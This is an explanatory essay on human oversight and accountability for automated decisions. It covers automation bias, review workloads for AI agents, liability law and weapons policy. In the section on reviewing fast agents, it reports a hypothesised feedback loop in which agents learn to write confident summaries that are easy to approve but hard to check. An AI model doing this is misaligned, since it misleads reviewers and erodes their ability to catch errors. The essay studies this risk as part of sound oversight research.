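The time available also affects how much an officer is to blame. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, as the officer did when she left the hospital letter unopened. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An officer would show strong bias if she read the letter and still refused the driver because she thought the program must know better. Jovchevski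 and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and see the strong form as misplaced deference that interferes with a person's autonomy and her duty to use her own judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues do not count a mistake as automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check. They attribute the wrongful deaths involving Lavender to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, to the extent that the Israeli analysts who used it lacked time to verify its targets. By the same reasoning, a bank officer with four minutes per case is not negligent when she skips a file that takes six minutes to open and read, but she probably is if the file takes one minute.

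### Alternatives, first impressions and reasons

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with two possible actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so a few effective options may be enough. The loan officer could have one button to request a missing document and another to offer a smaller loan. Faas and colleagues advise designers to give knowledge and real influence to overseers whose main task is to prevent ethically bad outcomes. They think limits on both may matter less for overseers whose main task is to improve performance.

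Giving people fewer options can even make their decisions more accurate. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the list has only one answer, the machine acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. This improved the accuracy of final decisions on certain tasks. But the person cannot supply the right answer when the list omits it, so the designer has to choose between higher average accuracy and the person's ability to correct the machine in unusual cases.

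People often find it hard to ignore bad advice once they have seen it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist contained an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. They also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

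The bank could reduce this effect by hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own view. Sterz and colleagues report that anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees, seems to weaken somewhat when a system makes people think for a while before deciding. However, people accept such systems less readily.

Recording an officer's first view would also help auditors tell careful agreement from blind approval, which the ResQu measure cannot do. Suppose an officer records her first view of 200 applications and the program disagrees with 30 of them. If she switches to the program's answer in 28 of the 30, the bank can check those cases to see whether she had good reason to. But she has to judge all 200 applications herself first, which may take nearly as long as working without the program.

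Having to give reasons may make her more attentive, but the loan screen requires them only when she disagrees. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a decision stand because they fear they could not explain changing it. The bank could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of her cases, whichever way she decided. She would write about 12 explanations a day and could not avoid them by agreeing.

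### Sending people fewer cases and prompting them to doubt

An office can also give its staff more time per case by sending them only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the program gets 12 of the day's 120 applications wrong. If the officer reviews all 120 at four minutes each, she catches 20% of the errors, or 2.4 a day on average. If the bank sends her only the 24 most doubtful applications, she has 20 minutes for each and might catch half the errors among them. If those 24 contain nine of the 12 errors, she catches an average of 4.5 a day, nearly twice as many in the same working hours.

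If the selected cases contain only four errors, she catches two, which is worse than before. In this example, selection helps only if it finds at least five of the 12 errors. The program may also be most confident about errors it cannot detect, such as its treatment of the taxi driver. To find out what the selection misses, the bank would therefore need to add some randomly chosen cases from the pile that nobody reviews.

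Other tools are meant to keep users from agreeing too easily with a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "Reflection Machines", which prompt a user to think critically about her decision, and "defeaters", which give her grounds to doubt the recommendation. For example, before the officer refuses the driver, she could see a notice that the program did not account for why his income fell. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users short questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. But if the same question appears 120 times a day, the officer will probably learn to click past it.

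Explaining how a program reached its result is a more popular remedy, but it has often failed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews experiments in which explanations did not help people use algorithmic predictions better. Some explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. A specific warning may work better than a general account of the program. Kupfer and colleagues found that the mock recruiters checked more when they had read that similar systems can make errors.

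The bank could test whether any of this works by planting applications with known errors among the real ones and counting how many its officers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They admit that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Officers might then learn to recognise the planted cases without getting better at finding real errors. Mitchell and colleagues leave most of their proposed measures for future research to evaluate.

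### The case against oversight rules

Green doubts that better design can make the general policy of requiring human oversight work. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a person keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

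Even a superficial human check can get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Human discretion also often fails, sometimes by adding its own errors and bias. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled algorithms that recommended release before trial, which left more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

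Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of the algorithm it used to help decide what support job seekers should get. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit when the algorithm works and let staff take the blame when it fails. Green thinks officials who do not trust an algorithm without many human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

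In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers who list what people and machines each do well and then assume that combining them will preserve these strengths. The combination can also have the weaknesses of both. People may slow the machine down and make it less consistent, while the machine's speed leaves them too little time to understand a case.

Misleading instruments contributed to what looks like a simple human error in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators uncovered the reactor core, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about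 it, so pilots did not get enough information from the training materials.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that many failures of human oversight are outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against making overseers scapegoats. This is another example of the moral crumple zone, except that here a law may have put the person in that position.

Human overseers sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, and Green himself mentions an example. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect, and a study found that they overruled many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues cite other such cases and describe the research on oversight as mixed. Overseers probably do best when they have information the machine lacks, as the loan officer would if she read the hospital letter.

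Crootof and colleagues reply that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the interface, the training and the organisation around them. They point to the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They also want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do. The bank might want its officer to correct errors, give applicants reasons, treat them with dignity, slow down hasty decisions or take responsibility. An officer who meets applicants and listens to them may protect their dignity even if she never corrects an error. If her job is to correct errors, she needs information and a working override.

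This reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. A well-designed system may produce good oversight, but an agency can still point to a badly designed one to reassure the public. Green therefore wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show that people can do the proposed oversight and to win public approval. That would put the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the system.

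### Reviewing fast agents

Agents make a reviewer's work much harder because they carry out many steps for each decision. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with an agent that takes 40 steps per application, such as fetching records, estimating income and drafting a letter. With 120 applications a day, the officer would have to approve 4,800 steps, or one every six seconds. If she approves only the final decision, she again has four minutes per application, but a mistake in step three may be hard to spot after 37 more steps.

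Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice doing the work herself, loses track of what the agent is doing, and is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve and hard to check.

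Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Their evidence that skills decline comes partly from users' own accounts and from early studies of other uses of AI. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but they have not yet demonstrated it.

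There is now good evidence that the number of reviewers can fall behind when output grows quickly. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review, rose from 21 to 44 a month per active developer between early 2025 and April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

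| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Human work increased, though these percentages don't show it. If 100 pull requests became 310, the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

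The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps many human reviews had caught little, or the automated reviewers caught as much. Good results would then be compatible with much less human oversight. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure, which misses many defects and doesn't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

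Their study supports only part of what Mitchell and colleagues argue. It found that people reviewed a smaller share of the work, perhaps only because they were too busy, but it did not test whether reviewers had become worse at finding errors. The fall in human review could still weaken accountability, because developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it. If nobody has read a change, it is harder to trace a later failure to someone who understands it.

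Reviewers also rely on AI to understand what they review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This may be the only way to keep up, but a reviewer who reads an AI summary of AI-written code may miss what the AI missed. Encouragingly, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the code are valid.

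An organisation can respond by limiting what its agents may do. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecoms. They propose that an organisation should match its agents' authority to its ability to test, contain and oversee them. Too little oversight creates danger, and too much creates needless friction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but it implies that if the bank's officers can properly review only 30 loans a day, the bank should not let an agent make 120 decisions a day that depend on their review.

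### When a human check makes decisions worse

Suppose a lending program decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, and a loan officer can overrule it. Each time she does, she either corrects a mistake or creates one, so she reduces errors only if the program was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules. Since the program is wrong in only 5% of all cases, its error rate in the cases she overrules must be more than ten times its overall rate. If she overrules 40 decisions and the program was wrong in 15 of them, she corrects 15 mistakes and creates 25, which raises the total from 50 to 60.

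As with the benefits program's cutoff, this threshold moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If unpaid loans do more harm than wrongful refusals, the officer needs stronger evidence to overrule a refusal than to overrule an approval.

A bank can check only some of a loan officer's overrides of its lending program. If she grants a loan that the program would have refused, the bank will see whether the customer repays it. If she refuses one that the program would have granted, nobody will learn whether that customer would have repaid. An officer who wrongly refuses many people could therefore look prudent for years.

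*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) contrasts the impulse to require a human in the loop by law with the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. If a person makes a system worse, such a law harms the people it should protect. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from American aircraft carriers. The navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, the pilot should "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

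Kahn says the pilot is still responsible. This is plausible if it means he has duties, such as watching the launch and responding properly if something goes wrong. But it would be unfair to blame him for a bad angle that the computer chose while he followed the manual. The navy still has good reason to keep a pilot in the aircraft, since he has to fly it after the launch.

The loan officer may have no such further task. If she has no information that the program lacks, overrules it badly and cannot explain its scores, she does not help the applicant. The bank still benefits because it can put her name on the refusal. She would be more useful if the program decided routine applications and she handled the disputed ones, with enough time to hear why the taxi driver's income fell and the power to grant his loan.

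## Assigning accountability without a human in every decision

If a bank's program decides routine loans and a loan officer handles only the disputed ones, nobody at the bank looks at most refusals. The bank can still decide in advance who will answer for them by making someone accountable for the whole system. The law can add duties to pay for harm, explain decisions or keep records.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example runs its triage system without a nurse confirming each result, and appoints its medical director to answer for the system's decisions. One evening the system assigns a three-hour wait to a man with early signs of a heart attack, and he suffers permanent heart damage. The director never saw his case. She and the developer had both tested the system carefully.

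### Taking responsibility by declaring it

People can take on some duties just by saying so, as when someone promises to help a friend move house. In 2015 Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that responsibility for military robots could work in a similar way. As a condition of holding her post, a senior officer would sign a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, even if nothing else connected her to the harm.

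The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the medical director took every reasonable care, she did nothing wrong, and her saying that she deserves blame does not make it true. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she signed the declaration. Criminal law does sometimes convict people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing people who are trying to surrender.

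Kiener thinks people can take on something narrower, which he calls answerability, a duty to explain a harm to the people it affected. This may lead to further duties to apologise, ask how they are doing and prevent a repeat. His argument builds on David Owens's account of promises. A promise gives the person who receives it some control, because she can insist on it or release the other person from it. People value having this control and being able to give it to others. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being *owed* an explanation. The patient could then demand one or decline it, whereas he could only hope for one that the hospital gave as a courtesy.

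Only someone involved in building or using the system can take on this duty, since an apology from a stranger might insult the patient or distract from the people he wants to hear from. That person can take it on before or after the harm. Volunteers may not come forward, so Kiener would allow organisations to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. For example, the hospital could write it into the director's contract.

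For Kiener, a patient's need for an explanation does not by itself oblige the hospital to give one, because wanting to be owed something does not create a duty. A man cannot oblige his neighbour to paint his house by wishing for it. Even where a duty already exists, a declaration of responsibility makes it more definite and lets the victim know whom to ask. This benefit does not depend on there being a responsibility gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. A patient who faces a dozen slightly responsible people needs someone to step forward just as much as a patient who faces none.

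But a declaration cannot give the director knowledge she lacks. If nobody can find out why the system made the man wait, she cannot tell him what he most wants to know. Answerability is also only half of accountability, because it carries no penalty.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard ask for moral responsibility as well as answerability. Designers, developers and users of autonomous weapons know that they cannot predict everything the weapons will do. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that someone who goes ahead anyway can accept moral responsibility for the unforeseen effects too, hoping that none occur. They call this a "moral gambit".

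The gambit has to be voluntary. A superior cannot order it, it cannot come with a rank, and a clause in a job contract is not enough. Taddeo and Blanchard also expect the armed forces to help people make an informed choice by buying systems that people can understand, testing their predictability, keeping traceable records and planning how to correct mistakes. They allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure anyone, because with lethal weapons the person who accepts responsibility would be gambling with other people's lives.

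Kiener's objection to the blank check seems to apply here too. An officer who took every precaution and lost her bet was unlucky. Taddeo and Blanchard can answer that she knew the risk and freely accepted responsibility for it. That makes it fair to ask her for an explanation, and perhaps her resignation, but it is harder to see how it makes her a worse person than a colleague who took the same bet and won.

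The armed forces would also have to hold the officer to the responsibility she accepted. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If an army likewise doesn't punish an officer whose gambit fails, accepting responsibility will have few consequences for her beyond a guilty conscience.

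Strict enforcement could cause the opposite problem. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration say it approves drugs too cautiously, because people blame it for a harmful drug it let through but seldom for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one. The medical director could face the same incentive. If the hospital blamed her for each of the system's 60 serious errors a year, but not for the 100 that nurses would make, she could avoid blame by leaving the decisions to nurses.

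### California's ban on one excuse

Lawmakers can assign responsibility even when no one accepts it voluntarily. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

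Before the law passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that no defendant was known to have won with this argument. Air Canada had tried a similar one. Its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

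If the heart patient sues in California, neither the hospital nor the developer can defend itself by saying the system acted alone. But he still has to prove every part of his case. In a negligence claim, that includes showing that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured him. The law also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

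AB 316 still lets a careful hospital use its best defence, which is evidence that no human could have foreseen the harm. This is also the usual argument for a responsibility gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that courts may struggle with harm that neither developers nor deployers could foresee. The law stops defendants from blaming the software, but the hospital and the developer can still blame each other or the nurse on duty.

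Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that AB 316 is based on a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer installs it and a user directs it. Agents that choose their own steps fit this model poorly. She wants lawmakers to require records that make an agent's actions traceable, before courts have to improvise after a serious accident.

Policymakers and experts disagree more broadly about whether existing American law is good enough. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt the law covers agents that go rogue. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants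 Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic and finds that AI largely fits traditional liability law. A German ruling from June 2026 supports this view. According to the security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. But Google wrote the software, ran it and published the results on its own site, so there was only one company to hold liable. Existing law will be harder to apply to an agent that runs on one company's model, inside a second company's product, on a customer's instructions.

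### Payment without proof of carelessness

In Europe, the patient may not need to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable, so they must pay for harm from a defective product even if they took reasonable care. The directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), it treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

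Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. If the hospital installed its triage system in 2025, the patient would have to rely on older rules, which did not clearly cover software.

Under the new rules he has to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused his injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider that it keeps learning after release. One bad result is not enough to prove a defect. The developer could argue that a system that makes 40 fewer serious errors a year than the nurses is as safe as anyone can expect. Courts will therefore have to decide how good a triage system should be, which is close to the question of reasonable care that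 strict liability was supposed to avoid.

The directive also makes proof easier in other respects. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect is likely. The developer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Where the defence remains, a patient harmed by an undiscoverable defect could receive no payment from the developer.

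The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover purely financial losses, so its strict liability does not help with most of the decisions that banks and welfare agencies automate. Neither the taxi driver who was wrongly refused a bank loan nor the delivery riders who lost their benefits could use it.

Where strict liability does apply, it can make safety tests worthwhile for a developer that cares only about money. Suppose half the patients who suffer lasting injuries from the triage system win compensation, and each successful claim costs the developer €100,000. An extra test that costs €50,000 and prevents two such injuries would save the developer €100,000 on average, so it runs the test. No one has to prove that skipping the test would have been careless. But if only one injured patient in ten wins compensation,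 the test saves just €20,000 and the developer skips it. Strict liability still depends on patients discovering that a machine's mistake injured them.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including triage in emergency departments. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

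The Act generally does not require a person to approve each decision. The hospital could let the system sort patients by itself as long as a trained staff member could watch it, overrule it and switch it off. How well she could do this depends on how her task is designed, but the Act at least makes the hospital and the developer responsible for giving her the means to do it.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date may apply to a triage system that also counts as a medical device. So in December 2026 the patient's hospital does not yet have to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

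The delay could also weaken his claim for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the oversight duties apply, a developer that gave staff no way to override the system might trigger this presumption. Until then, the patient can't rely on those duties to support his claim.

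The Act itself gives him no compensation, since the fines go to the state. It does provide for an explanation. A person whom a high-risk system's output seriously affects can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Here is how the patient would fare under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Blame | Explanation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director declares herself answerable | No, unless she was at fault | Yes, as far as she knows the reasons | No |
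| AB 316 with California's negligence law | Only if he proves carelessness | Only what comes out in the lawsuit | Only if he proves carelessness |
| Product Liability Directive | Not needed | Only what comes out in the lawsuit | Yes, if he proves a defect or a court presumes one |
| AI Act, once its duties apply | Fines for breaking the rules | Yes, from the hospital | No |

None of these arrangements alone gives him everything he might want, but they can be combined. In a European country, he could hear from the director what happened and claim compensation from the developer.

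### Named owners and decision records

Most laws impose duties on organisations, which then have to decide who will carry them out. Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026 to help with this. It advises organisations to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, to divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and their suppliers, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

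At the hospital, a sensible division of accountability would match what each person has the power to do. The medical director decides whether to use the system and how cautious it should be. A senior nurse on each shift can switch it off. A named engineer at the developer has to investigate any fault within a day or two. If the director had to answer for the system but needed the finance department's permission to pause it, she would be like an employee blamed for a machine they cannot control.

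Owners also need records, because a director who never saw the patient can learn what happened only from what the system stored. A useful record would include the symptoms and measurements the system received, the priority it gave him, the software version, and the name of whoever last changed the settings. Investigators could then rerun the case. For an agent, they would also need its instructions and a list of each tool it used. Srinivasan wants the law to require this kind of traceability. But the hospital would hold more sensitive data for longer, and a complete list of an agent's steps may still not reveal why it took them.

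An organisation should not name the agent as the owner, since an agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, and Air Canada's attempt to hold its chatbot responsible failed. But managing agents like ordinary software would also be a mistake, because an agent that takes 40 steps without approval is in practice making decisions. A hospital that ignored this might give the agent too much access or fail to record what it did. The hospital can recognise that the agent makes decisions and still hold a person accountable for them.

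### Rules on autonomous weapons

The US armed forces already assign much of the accountability for autonomous weapons in advance. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive does not define a minimum level of human judgment or require a person to approve each attack.

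This flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a missile defence system and a drone that hunts vehicles. But a directive is an internal rule that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite without asking Congress, and its leaders want to adopt AI quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department to do so at "wartime speed".

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can only rubber-stamp what the machine has chosen. A legal minimum would make human involvement the default, and someone would have to justify full autonomy.

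Five seconds is very little time to assess an attack. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq had ten seconds, and staff who checked the Israeli Lavender system's targets reportedly often took about 20 seconds. Those cases suggest that a person with too little information can fail even with more time. The rule could then make an operator take the blame for an attack she had no real chance to assess.

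Commanders may want waivers in exactly the situations where mistakes are hardest to stop. ARI accepts that autonomy is most useful when an enemy jams communications, because a weapon that needs a human's permission would stop working. Autonomy is also most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back. A waiver does at least identify the commander who decided to skip human review, so investigators would know whom to question. That commander's position would resemble the moral gambit in the lethal form that Taddeo and Blanchard reject.

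ARI's other proposal, to certify AI systems before the Pentagon buys them, may do more good. Suppliers would have to show that a system meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, and document its training data, known failures and appropriate uses. ARI points out that once a weapon is in service, it is largely too late to change how well people can oversee it. Certification makes suppliers responsible while they can still change the design, and the documentation records what they knew.

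### When someone pays and no one explains

Suppose the developer's insurer offers the heart patient a generous settlement, and he accepts. He can now afford his treatment, but he may never learn why the system made him wait. The hospital may not learn why either, if the insurer finds it cheaper to pay than to investigate. If the system underrates a particular combination of symptoms, the next patient with those symptoms will wait too.

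Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* explains why unexplained decisions are more likely with agents. An organisation can usually explain a decision by asking the person who approved it, but there may be no one to ask if an agent carried out every step. A court can still order the company to pay, since strict liability does not require anyone to know why the product failed.

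The threat of a lawsuit can make explanations less likely. A hospital's lawyers may tell its director not to talk to the patient, in case he uses anything she says against the hospital in court. If the case settles, the agreement may forbid the patient to discuss it, so other patients do not hear about the fault. And when each error costs its victim only a few hundred dollars, as Air Canada's did, most people will not sue, so no one will have to explain the error.

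Aviation separates the two tasks. Accident investigators try to find out why an aircraft crashed without deciding who should pay, and they publish what they find so that other airlines can prevent the same accident. On a smaller scale, a hospital could investigate every serious triage error whether or not the patient sues, tell him what it found, and search its records for others with the same symptoms. The director would need the developer's cooperation, so the hospital should require it in the purchase contract.
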